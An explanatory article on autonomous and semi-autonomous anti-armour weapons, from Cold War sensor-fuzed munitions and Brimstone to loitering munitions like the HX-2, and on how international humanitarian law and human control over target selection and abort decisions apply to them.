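# Autonomous anti-armour weapons and human control over their attacks

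## Anti-armour weapons, autonomy and the rules of attack

Armour is the military term for tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles, such as infantry carriers. A tank has a large gun, thick plating and tracks for crossing rough ground, and soldiers on foot have few means of stopping one. Anti-armour weapons are made to destroy such vehicles. They range from mines and shoulder-fired rockets to guided missiles and, more recently, small drones.

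Attackers prefer to strike armour from a standoff distance, meaning beyond the range of the target's own weapons, because a tank crew that can see its attacker can usually shoot back. But the farther away the attackers are, the less they see of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the longer the weapon takes to arrive. With many guided weapons, a person compensates by watching the target and steering the weapon until impact. In some newer weapons, sensors and software do part of this work, and in a few they also select the target.

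### The five steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attack on one target. Strictly speaking it runs from the decision to strike to the impact, but much of what makes the decision sound or unsound happens earlier, and somebody has to look at the result. It is therefore useful to follow an attack through five steps:

- **Find:** notice that something is there.
- **Identify:** establish what it is and whose it is.
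- **Decide:** settle whether to attack it.
- **Strike:** launch the weapon and bring it to the target.
- **Assess:** check what the strike did.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) divide the same work into smaller tasks, including tracking and prioritising targets, aiming, timing the shot, homing in on the target and detonating. They add that these tasks do not all matter equally for human control, and a machine that times the detonation raises fewer worries than one that picks the target.

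A soldier with a wire-guided missile is watching a road. Through the sight she sees a shape moving behind a hedge (find). She waits until it clears the hedge, makes out a turret and a gun, and checks that it is not one of her own side's tanks (identify). She looks at what else is on the road, considers her orders, and decides to fire (decide). While the missile flies, she keeps steering it through a thin wire that unspools behind it (strike). With a laser-guided missile, she or a colleague would keep a laser on the tank instead. Afterwards she checks whether the tank has stopped and whether anyone has climbed out (assess).

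Even this attack is partly automated, since electronics turn her corrections into movements of the missile's fins. But the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes laser- and wire-guided munitions as "manually guided by the operator" and exempts them from its rules. The soldier had looked at the vehicle herself. She decided to attack it shortly before the impact and could still steer the missile away after firing. Her decision covered one tank on one stretch of road.

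### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to attack only targets a human has selected. The distinction depends on whether the weapon or a human selects the targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or sound. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know which vehicle will set it off, or exactly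 where and when. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Mines fit the description, as do sensor-fuzed munitions, which scan the ground below them and fire at a vehicle their sensors detect. So do some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed aircraft that wait over an area before diving on a target. The description excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to an object a person has already chosen.

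The Department of Defense lets an operator select a single target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator could, for example, select the six tanks now crossing a river. A model of tank is not specific enough, because a weapon set to attack any tank of that model would select the targets itself. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, help identify them, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight.

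Some writers consider this definition of autonomy too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view, shared by the United States, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, among others. The expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has adopted a similar one. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades and, read literally, even a combat dog. They propose keeping it as a base and adding further terms for each purpose. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz went further, arguing that any definition covering a wide range of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, since the worry was about future ones. Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), would reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that sense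 and adapt to their surroundings. He calls mines and traditional homing missiles merely automatic because their behaviour is predictable.

Predictability matters in the law of attack. But a predictable weapon can still strike a vehicle that no human has looked at, and for anti-armour weapons this is the most important fact to know. The broad definition of "autonomous" covers weapons that can do this, which is a good reason to keep it here, as long as readers don't take the label as a judgement on the weapon.

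### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing and acting. In Scharre and Horowitz's terms, a human is *in* the loop when the machine does part of a task and waits for a person before continuing. A human is *on* the loop when the machine can carry out the task alone but a person monitors it and can intervene. A human is *out of* the loop when nobody can intervene.

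These phrases are less precise than they sound. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The commander can switch it off, so perhaps a human is on the loop. But the entry classes the gun as "out of the loop" because, once running, it selects targets and fires by itself, faster than a person could follow. It concludes that "on the loop" and "out of the loop" differ only in degree. Terminology also varies between sources. Scharre and Horowitz use "semiautonomous" for a human in the loop, while *Warfare* uses it for a human on the loop.

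A larger problem is that the phrases leave out what the person knew, when they made the decision, and how wide an area it covered. The soldier with the wire-guided missile, who knew what she was attacking, is "in the loop", but so is an operator who sees a blurred shape on a screen, boxed and labelled "tank", and presses a button on the strength of that label. "Out of the loop" describes both a weapon that somebody released ten seconds before impact at a column in plain view and one that somebody set to search hours earlier. In either case, the decision could cover one field or a district with several villages.

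Scharre and Horowitz make a similar point by comparing a mine with a toaster. Both rely on simple switches and work with the human out of the loop, but their risks are very different. They conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying the task it performs. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add that one can usually learn more about whether a weapon is permissible from the context and limits of its use than from the system itself.

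Borsari argues that having the human out of the loop need not be a problem if the weapon works from the same information, parameters and firm rules of engagement that an operator would have had, and cannot override them. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues instead that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that the user has to understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate. Borsari's condition is hard to meet when time passes between launch and strike. An operator watching at the last moment would notice a bus that had just pulled up beside the tank, but parameters set an hour earlier would not include it. His argument is much stronger when the delay is short and the area is empty.

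### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war, applies to an attack on a tank whatever the weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

**Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy tank driving towards the front meets both conditions, and a tractor in the next field meets neither. The ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker activates a weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

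Distinction also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, or a wounded gunner lies beside the track, the tank may well remain a lawful target, but no one may direct an attack at these people. Their status can change within seconds, and even humans can find the change hard to recognise, partly because there is no single agreed way of surrendering. Some states, including France and Belgium, read a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, read it as a wish to talk. A sensor may also have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. The ICRC raises these points chiefly about weapons aimed at people, but they also apply to anti-armour weapons because crews sometimes leave their vehicles.

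**Proportionality** forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a tank beside a house with a family inside is shelling a trapped infantry company, destroying it offers a large military advantage. If the tank has broken down well behind the front, the same strike poses the same danger to the family for far less advantage and may be unlawful, even though the tank looks identical in both cases. The first edition of the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also counts foreseeable indirect harm, which in a town could include the loss of water or power to people several streets away.

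Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder when a weapon can make several strikes. Some states hold that the advantage must be judged for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only where the strikes are linked, for example as parts of one concerted operation against a single composite objective. Otherwise each strike must be justified by its own advantage, so an attacker could not justify damage to a house beside one tank by counting the advantage of destroying an unrelated tank across the valley.

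The rule on **precautions in attack** requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take every feasible step to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to them. A step is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Attackers must do what they can to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit the harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is wrong or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. With the tank beside the house, they might check the target again, use a smaller warhead, or wait until the tank reaches open country. If children run out of the house while the missile is in the air, they may have to steer it into the field. According to the ICRC, instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves because the duty to call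 off an attack continues.

The soldier with the guided missile can apply all three rules to one tank, at one place, with the scene in front of her, but the user of an autonomous weapon cannot. On the ICRC's reading, an attack with such a weapon begins when a human activates it, and the user must judge at that point whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it remains active. The user must also account for changes a reasonable person would foresee. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, so this is a serious interpretation but not settled law. Under this interpretation, each additional hour or village adds possible strikes that somebody has to assess before launch, and the ICRC holds that this is manageable only under strict limits.

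### Why armour is a revealing case

Lawyers call a tank a military objective *by nature* because its intrinsic character is military. Other things become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a target while it carries them but ordinarily not afterwards, and a weapon activated in the morning has no way to determine whether the lorry will be a target at noon. A tank's status is far more stable, and tanks look unlike most of what civilians own. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by a military submarine's signature, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one meant for soldiers' utility trucks, which could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Tanks are much closer to the submarine case. For much the same reasons, Borsari expects autonomous targeting to stay largely with specific sets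 of targets that are easy to tell from civilian objects and for which reliable training data are plentiful.

Armour is therefore about as favourable a case as land warfare offers for letting a machine select the target, but hard questions clearly remain, and better recognition of tanks will not resolve them. According to the ICRC, militaries have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and nearly always under live supervision. Tanks, however, drive through farmland and park between houses. A target profile based on heat and outline fits a tank just as well after its crew have climbed out to surrender, and it contains no information about who is in the building next door.

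## Munitions that search for a vehicle after launch

Weapons that select a tank without a human first looking at it date from the Cold War. NATO planners expected to face far more Warsaw Pact armour than they could match, and they feared that a rapid collapse of their conventional forces would push them to use nuclear weapons early. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, NATO responded with a concept called Follow-on Forces Attack, published in 1986. The alliance planned to destroy the second wave of armour before it could join the first, and some of the moving targets would be as far as 80 kilometres beyond the front line. Nobody could watch each tank at that distance and steer a missile into it, and air defences made it very dangerous for pilots to get close enough to do so.

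Navies had faced a similar problem earlier. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, begins its history of such weapons in May 1943 with Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that detected the sound of German submarines and steered towards it. On land, one answer was a munition that scans a small patch of ground as it falls.

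### How a sensor-fuzed munition works

A shell, rocket or bomb carries sensor-fuzed munitions to the target area and releases them. The American SADARM (short for "sense and destroy armour"), the Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are fired by artillery, with two submunitions in each shell. The American CBU-105 is a bomb that holds forty.

The gunner or aircrew choose where and when the carrier opens, usually because somebody has reported armour there. Each submunition then slows down and rotates as it descends, often under a parachute, so that its sensors sweep the ground. SADARM combined an infrared sensor, which picks up heat, with a radar. The CBU-105 combines infrared with a laser. When the readings match the stored pattern of a vehicle, the submunition detonates and drives a slug of metal into the roof, where a tank's armour is thin. If nothing matches, it is supposed to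 blow itself up. If that fails, its battery runs down and it can no longer fire.

The gunner may know that a tank company is crossing a certain field, but does not decide which tank each submunition will hit, or whether it will hit a tank at all. Think Defence describes Damocles, a European design of the 1980s, as firing at the top of any vehicle in view, which would include a farmer's lorry in the same field.

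The US Army planned to do the same over a much greater distance. Work reports that its ATACMS missile was to carry six BAT (Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology) submunitions up to 190 miles, where each would search for a different armoured vehicle, but the army never fielded that version. The Department of Defense counts weapons of this kind as semi-autonomous because a human selects the group of vehicles they attack.

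### The CBU-105 in Iraq and Yemen

The United States deployed the CBU-105 in 1999. According to Work, one bomb can cover at most 1,500 by 500 feet, or about ten football pitches. He writes that American forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq "with devastating effect". Human Rights Watch's *Yemen Saudis Using US Cluster Munitions* (2016) describes the same use as apparently very limited. Both could be right, since a few bombs can wreck a column of vehicles, but neither gives the number of bombs dropped or vehicles hit. Its use in Iraq therefore offers little basis for judging how well the submunitions chose their targets.

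Better evidence comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting the Houthi movement. Human Rights Watch documented CBU-105s in at least six airstrikes there, the latest on 15 February 2016 at a cement factory's quarry in Amran. A village of about 300 families lay less than a kilometre from the factory. Witnesses saw a bomb open in the air and scatter smaller ones, some of which exploded in the air and others on the mountainside. Workers later photographed three canisters that had come down with submunitions still attached, four in one and two in each of the others. Investigators found failures of this kind after at least three of the strikes.

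Those finds cast doubt on the US government's claim, reported by Human Rights Watch earlier in 2016, of a failure rate below 1 percent. Eight submunitions stuck in their canisters would be a fifth of one bomb's load, though more than one bomb may have fallen on the quarry. The US export rule limits unexploded submunitions to 1 percent "after arming", and a submunition that never left its canister may never have armed. The claim could therefore be true in the rule's sense but of little use to a villager trying to judge what might be lying on the road.

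More seriously, Human Rights Watch found no destroyed or damaged armoured vehicles at any of the strike sites, and no evidence that the attacks had involved armour. In the port town of Hodaida, a strike in December 2015 injured a woman and two children in their homes. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Textron, responded to criticism by saying that the weapons "are made to target armored-vehicles" and that the company was not in the plane dropping the bomb. The aircrew do choose where to release the bomb, and the sensor can only select among the objects beneath it, which limits its value as a safeguard. If the aircrew release the bomb over a place without tanks, the best outcome the design allows is that all forty submunitions destroy themselves by exploding, possibly over a street.

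American export terms required buyers to use cluster munitions only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians were known to be present or normally lived. According to Human Rights Watch, the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen apparently broke those terms. Saudi Arabia admitted using the CBU-105 once, in April 2015. The United Arab Emirates, which also owned some, denied using them in Yemen.

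### Why the cluster munitions treaty exempts some of them

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. By April 2016 a hundred countries had ratified it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and Yemen had not signed it.

Article 2(2)(c), as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011), excludes munitions with all of five listed characteristics from the definition of a cluster munition. Rheinmetall, one of the companies behind SMArt 155, also reproduces the full list in its paper *Convention on cluster munitions*.

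**The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions.** BONUS and SMArt 155 have two. The CBU-105 has forty in ten canisters, so it fails even if each canister counts as one submunition. The limit applies to the whole munition, so the same submunition can be lawful in one carrier and banned in another. According to Think Defence, the British firm Hunting Engineering proposed a dispenser in 1991 with up to sixteen SADARM submunitions. It would fail this condition, while a shell with two of them would pass.

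Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, which excludes the small bomblets that older cluster bombs scattered in large numbers. The submunitions in BONUS and SMArt 155 are heavy enough, but those in the CBU-105 are slightly too light.

To be exempt from the treaty, a weapon's submunitions must each be designed to detect and engage a single target object. All three weapons meet this condition. A plain bomblet that explodes wherever it lands cannot, so the treaty makes a degree of autonomy a requirement for exemption. The text refers only to a "target object" and does not require the submunition to be able to distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

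All three weapons have an electronic self-destruction mechanism. The treaty defines self-destruction as an automatic mechanism, additional to the main one, that ensures the munition is destroyed.

The munition must have an **electronic self-deactivating feature**, meaning that it becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. All three weapons meet this requirement too.

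The CBU-105 thus meets the last three conditions and fails the first two. The World (2015) reported that the bomb at first seemed likely to escape the ban because of its safeguards, but that weapons experts and campaigners regard it as a cluster bomb. In April 2016 an Emirati diplomat told campaigners that his country was not using it because the convention banned it.

Opponents of these weapons do not trust the safeguards. Steve Goose, who directed arms work at Human Rights Watch and chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, said after the Yemen attacks that sensor-fuzed weapons were clearly not as reliable or intelligent as their promoters had claimed. He was speaking of the CBU-105, which the treaty does not exempt. But his complaint also applies to the reasoning behind the exemption, because the five conditions specify how a munition is built without setting a maximum failure rate or requiring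 a test. A shell whose self-destruction mechanism often failed would still qualify for the exemption.

The best reply to this is the low number of submunitions. If both submunitions in a BONUS shell fail, they leave two unexploded objects on the ground, and even those should become inert when their batteries run down. That is a small danger compared with what an ordinary cluster bomb can leave behind. The exemption is reasonable for its stated purpose of avoiding area effects and unexploded remnants, but it does not address who selects the target. If an exempted shell fires at a school bus, the ordinary questions of distinction and precautions arise, and the five conditions do not help to answer them.

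### Brimstone and the return of the human operator

The first version of Brimstone, a British air-launched missile of about 50 kilograms, took the idea of searching for a target considerably further. Brimstone carries no submunitions, so the cluster munitions treaty does not apply to it. The Ministry of Defence asked in 1992 for a completely autonomous anti-armour weapon that would work by day or night in all weathers, and awarded the contract in November 1996. According to Hansard's *Air-launched Anti-armour Weapon* (1999), the defence minister John Spellar told Parliament that the weapon should reduce the strength of enemy armoured forces "as early and as far forward as possible". The Royal Air Force (RAF) brought it into service in March 2005.

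Before launch, the crew entered an area for the missile to search. The missile flew there using its own navigation and began searching only at a set point, so it could pass over friendly troops on the way. It then compared what its radar detected with a stored library of targets. The crew could also set limits beyond which the missile would stop searching or destroy itself. Crews could destroy tanks they had never seen. Think Defence quotes the RAF as saying that in the "indirect" mode, crews launch when the targets are not visible from the aircraft.

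In trials in California in October 2005, 30 of 31 Brimstone missiles hit their targets, which included tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. According to Think Defence, the crews had designated targets in these tests, either by eye through the cockpit display or with a targeting pod. The result is therefore better evidence of how reliably Brimstone could hit a vehicle than of how reliably it could choose the right one on a road with civilian traffic.

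In 2007 the RAF began an urgent programme to add a seeker that follows reflected laser light to the missile, so that a person could mark the target. The modified version flew its first operational sortie over Iraq in December 2008. The ministry had not taken up a laser-guided version that the manufacturer's forerunner offered in 2000, but by 2007 the RAF was fighting a different kind of war.

Official statements at the time were vague about the reason for the change. The head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, said it would give "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment" (FlightGlobal, 2008). The ministry said only that it wanted to make existing weapons more suitable for their environment. Neither mentioned rules of engagement, the orders governing when and against what troops may use force. The magazine's reporter, rather than an official, explained that a "man-in-the-loop"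 function would reduce the risk of targeting errors and of harm to bystanders.

The trade press was more explicit. FlightGlobal wrote in 2011 that the original radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement for current conflicts. Defense Media Network called the original weapon unusable under rules that required a person to watch the engagement until impact. It explained that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The manufacturer's product page, MBDA's *Precision Attack Weapon*, gives this account some support by listing a human-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

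A second reason for the laser was that the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had few tanks, and an anti-tank radar is of little use against a building. An RAF pilot who flew the first sortie praised the new missile because it could engage people and buildings as well as fast-moving vehicles. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) likewise recommends the laser for stationary targets that reflect little or no radar energy. Torpy's remark about "the targets we're up against" fits this explanation at least as well as the one based on rules of engagement. Those rules very probably mattered, since the manufacturer advertises the feature in those terms, but the official statements from 2008 do not establish that they were the only or even the main reason.

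The RAF kept the radar mode, and two attacks in Libya in 2011 show how crews chose between radar and laser guidance. In July a crew used a single laser-capable missile to destroy a Gaddafi government tank sheltering in a town alleyway. According to Think Defence, the strike did not damage the surrounding buildings. On 15 September, near Sebha in the south, two Tornado aircraft fired a large salvo of the original radar-guided missiles at a large concentration of armoured vehicles. This was the first time anyone had used the original missiles in combat. According to the British government statement *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, crews had previously fired Brimstone singly with laser guidance, but the radar could guide each missile in a salvo to a separate target.

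Think Defence reports that the Sebha attack used 22 missiles and destroyed eight vehicles, while Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* gives the number of missiles as 24. The number of vehicles destroyed does not show whether the other missiles hit the same vehicles, missed, or found no target and destroyed themselves, which are very different outcomes for anyone living nearby. When a missile is laser-guided, the person holding the beam on the target at least knows where it was meant to go.

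Rules of engagement can therefore require more human involvement than the weapon needs, and commanders can relax that requirement where the surroundings allow it. In the same war, the RAF required different levels of human involvement for attacks in the town and on the massed armour at Sebha. This control is flexible, but it depends entirely on who writes the rules. Britain later supplied Brimstone to Ukraine. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power researcher Justin Bronk says that the first version, which experts believe Ukraine received, can find and destroy vehicles within a grid its operators assign. The RAF's restrictions on using the missile that way do not apply to Ukrainian forces.

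### How large a search commanders would accept

The United States tested a weapon that could search a far larger area, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), but decided not to field it. Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and moved on. Work writes that it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. That area is more than two thousand times what a CBU-105 covers.

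The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders judged the risk of attacks on the wrong objects too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A radio link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would also have raised the price and given an enemy something new to attack. Work takes the decision as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon it cannot use responsibly. The decision is reasonable evidence of caution in one case. However, the same government approved the sale of CBU-105s to Saudi Arabia, and a small search area did not prevent what happened there.

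With all of these weapons except Brimstone in its laser mode, a person chooses a place and time, and the munition selects the vehicle. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a report for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Kayser (2021) distinguishes them from weapons whose operator chooses the exact location and time of the force. Sensor-fuzed munitions come close to giving the operator that control, because the gunner fixes the place to within a few hundred metres and the time to within seconds or minutes. LOCAAS would have given its operator far less. The value of even a tight limit depends on how much the user knows about what is inside it. The crews at Sebha had located a concentration of armour before they fired, whereas investigators at the Amran quarry found no sign that any armour had been there.

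## Loitering munitions and the power to call off an attack

A gunner cannot call back a shell after firing it. A sensor-fuzed munition scans the ground for only seconds, so a gunner who could see its sensor data would still have no time to act on it. A loitering munition, however, can circle for minutes or hours before it dives. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, these weapons are based on the premise that a missile might become more accurate by slowing down.

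If the weapon has a camera and a radio link, its operator can study a vehicle for longer while the weapon loiters, switch to a different vehicle, or break off the attack if, for example, a bus pulls up alongside. Manufacturers call breaking off the attack a "wave-off". Without the camera and the link, the weapon can still loiter, but the extra time is useful only to its own sensors and software.

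### From radars to tanks

Engineers developed the first loitering munitions in the 1980s to attack the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. The United States had lost more than 200 aircraft to such missiles in Vietnam alone. According to Brookings, the American HARM, an ordinary anti-radar missile, detonates about four and a half minutes after launch. The Israeli Harpy could search for two and a half hours.

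Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, describe the Harpy as a weapon that flies to an area its users set before launch and searches there for radio frequencies they have specified. If it detects a match, it dives on the source without anyone approving the attack. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. The weapon can therefore call off its own attack, but only because the signal has stopped. An ambulance stopping beside the radar would not make it break off, because the signal would not change. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it remains unclear whether any force has used the Harpy in this autonomous way.

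Israel Aerospace Industries, the Harpy's manufacturer, began work on a successor called the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it in 2009. The Harop has cameras and a two-way link. Its operator selects a target on the video and, according to the company, can abort the attack.

The video link brought a person back into the decision to attack, but it also widened the choice of targets, since a camera can show an operator many things besides radars. In 2016 a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. The claim comes from one side in a war. If it is correct, the volunteers may well have been lawful targets, but someone had to judge from aerial video who was inside the bus, a question that hardly arises when the target is a radar.

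A tank sends out no comparable radio signal, so either a person or image-recognition software has to identify it in an image. Of the 24 loitering munitions in Watts and Bode's catalogue, eight are anti-armour types, and several of those projects failed. No one bought South Korea's Devil Killer. Britain tested its Fire Shadow between 2008 and 2011, then dropped a plan to send it to Afghanistan because of doubts about its reliability. The Ministry of Defence eventually wrote off £95 million on it, according to Watts's submission to the British Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

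### Four anti-armour types compared

Israel's SkyStriker, the American Switchblade 600, Russia's Lancet-3 and the German HX-2 got further. The table relies largely on their manufacturers' claims. Watts and Bode collected the information on the first three up to January 2023, and the manufacturers may have changed the software since.

| Weapon | Who finds the vehicle | Who approves the strike | Until when a person can call it off | What happens if the link fails |
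|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyStriker | The operator, on video | The operator, by marking the target on a screen | Two seconds before impact | Watts and Bode give no information |
| Switchblade 600 | The operator, on video; analysts also report recognition software | The operator, through a required arming sequence | "At any time" | Watts and Bode give no information |
| Lancet-3 | The operator or another drone; the manufacturer says the weapon can also do it | The operator in manual mode; apparently nobody in the autonomous mode | Watts and Bode list no wave-off function | Watts and Bode give no information |
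| HX-2 | Another drone or sensor beforehand; onboard software can also recognise targets | The operator | Helsing gives no cut-off, but a lost link ends the power | After the order to strike, the drone finishes the attack alone |

The SkyStriker's cutoff of two seconds before impact is the most useful figure here because it is specific. AeroVironment's phrase for the Switchblade 600, "at any time", cannot be literally true, because at some point before impact it is too late for any command to turn the weapon away. A drone diving at 220 kilometres an hour, the top speed Helsing gives for the HX-2, covers about 120 metres in two seconds. The operator has to notice a child running towards the tank, understand what it means and press the button before those two seconds begin.

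The claims about the Lancet-3 are the hardest to reconcile. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, advertises it as able to locate and strike a target autonomously, and a spokesperson for the parent company called it "highly autonomous" in June 2022. But it also sends live video to an operator, who can inspect the target and steer the weapon by hand. Watts and Bode draw on a review of strikes in Ukraine by Oryx, a group that analyses open-source images of the war. The review found attacks on tanks, artillery and air defences, with varying accuracy, and the targeting software appeared to be designed mainly for stationary objects. This is evidence of what the Lancet hits, but video of a strike on a tank does not show whether a person or the software selected the target.

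### The HX-2 after the link is lost

The HX-2, which is newer than the catalogue, weighs 12 kilograms, and Helsing gives its range as up to 100 kilometres. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes an attack as starting with a target that another system has already identified.

On its *HX-2* product page, Helsing advertises that the drone can "search for, re-identify and engage targets" without a signal and promises that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Both claims can be true only if every critical decision comes before the signal is lost, because an operator who has lost contact can neither approve a new target nor stop the attack.

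Odessa Journal reported Brünjes, a Helsing representative, as saying that the drone could technically find and strike a target after losing contact, but that Helsing was not enabling this for Ukrainian forces "at the moment". However, the drone could complete an attack without the link if the operator had already locked on to the target and ordered the strike. Janes also reports him as saying that Ukraine would not use the automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens.

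The restriction that stops the weapon from searching for targets on its own is therefore a software choice, and Helsing can update the software by radio. The restriction requires a person to select the target, but it does not ensure that anyone can call off the attack. If the link fails after the order to strike and a school bus then stops beside the tank, nobody can intervene. Small drones with a target lock have the same limitation.

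Evidence from outside the company is about how well the HX-2 works rather than who selects its targets, but some of it bears on control. Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026), citing internal German defence ministry data obtained by Politico, reports that the drone hit its target in five of 14 missions in Ukraine and that most of the failures were technical, not caused by Russian jamming. Geekweek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?*, relaying Welt's reporting on the same missions, lists an unstable video feed and limited automatic target detection among the faults. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some drones arrived without their AI guidance and that jamming disrupted the links to operators, citing a Bloomberg story about an internal German military presentation.

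Helsing disputes that Ukraine paused its orders. The company says that 14 missions are too few for reliable statistics and that the HX-2 hit nearly every time in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The sample is indeed small. If the missions were comparable and independent, five hits in 14 would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. But even 65 percent is far below what Helsing reports from its tests, so the drone very probably did worse at the front than in the tests. For human control, the unstable video matters more than the hit rate, because an operator whose picture keeps breaking up may have the authority to call off an attack but be unable to see the reason to do it.

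Germany has since run its own live-warhead trials of two rival drones. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), the Virtus completed them in August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November. Germany's firm orders so far cover only qualifying the weapons for service, and an armoured brigade in Lithuania is due to receive them from 2027. UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*, summarising a Defense News report, adds that the procurement agency published neither the number of launches nor the success rates. The agency was checking whether the drones hit targets that someone had designated and whether the warheads worked. Such a test can show that a drone carries out an order to strike, but not how well an operator can identify a vehicle through the camera or how late an order to stop still works.

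### What Watts and Bode found

Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. It covers weapons that at least 16 states have acquired, and records each one's range, intended targets and automated functions. Where they found no information, they wrote "No Data Available".

The researchers acknowledge the limits of this method. They had neither used the weapons nor watched anyone test them. Their sources used the word "autonomy" vaguely and sometimes contradicted each other. Above all, they did not know the rules of engagement under which armies operated the weapons, so they could not tell whether armies had switched on the functions described in the brochures. Much of the technical information came from manufacturers, who have an interest in promoting their products.

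Bode and Watts raise three concerns in the accompanying report, the first of which is uncertainty about human control. Most manufacturers say that a person must approve each strike, but some also hint that their weapons could attack without approval. Wahid Nawabi, the head of AeroVironment, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts call this a latent capability and expect that an army under pressure might eventually use it. They also doubt that operators under fire will work as calmly as the ones in the advertisements, so people who have the power to intervene may not use it well.

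Their second concern is the use of loitering munitions against people and in populated areas. Of the 24 weapons, 14 have target profiles for people and 18 are offered for use in towns. This concern is less relevant to attacks on armour, and Bode and Watts accept that a target profile for an armoured fighting vehicle may be reasonable. But the categories overlap. UVision, an Israeli company, advertises its Hero-120 as ideal for anti-tank missions and also for striking people in urban areas, so an army that buys it to stop tanks could use it for both.

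The third concern is that these weapons can have indiscriminate effects over a wide area. Bode and Watts give ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres and flight times of 15 minutes to six hours for the anti-armour and anti-personnel types (though their catalogue lists 100 kilometres for the SkyStriker). They argue that anything within range that matches the target profile might become a target, and that nobody knows at launch where the warhead will land. This objection is serious for a weapon that searches alone but much weaker when an operator approves each strike, because the range then only limits where the operator can choose to attack. A long-range gun can also hit anything within its reach, but its range matters less than who decides where to aim it.

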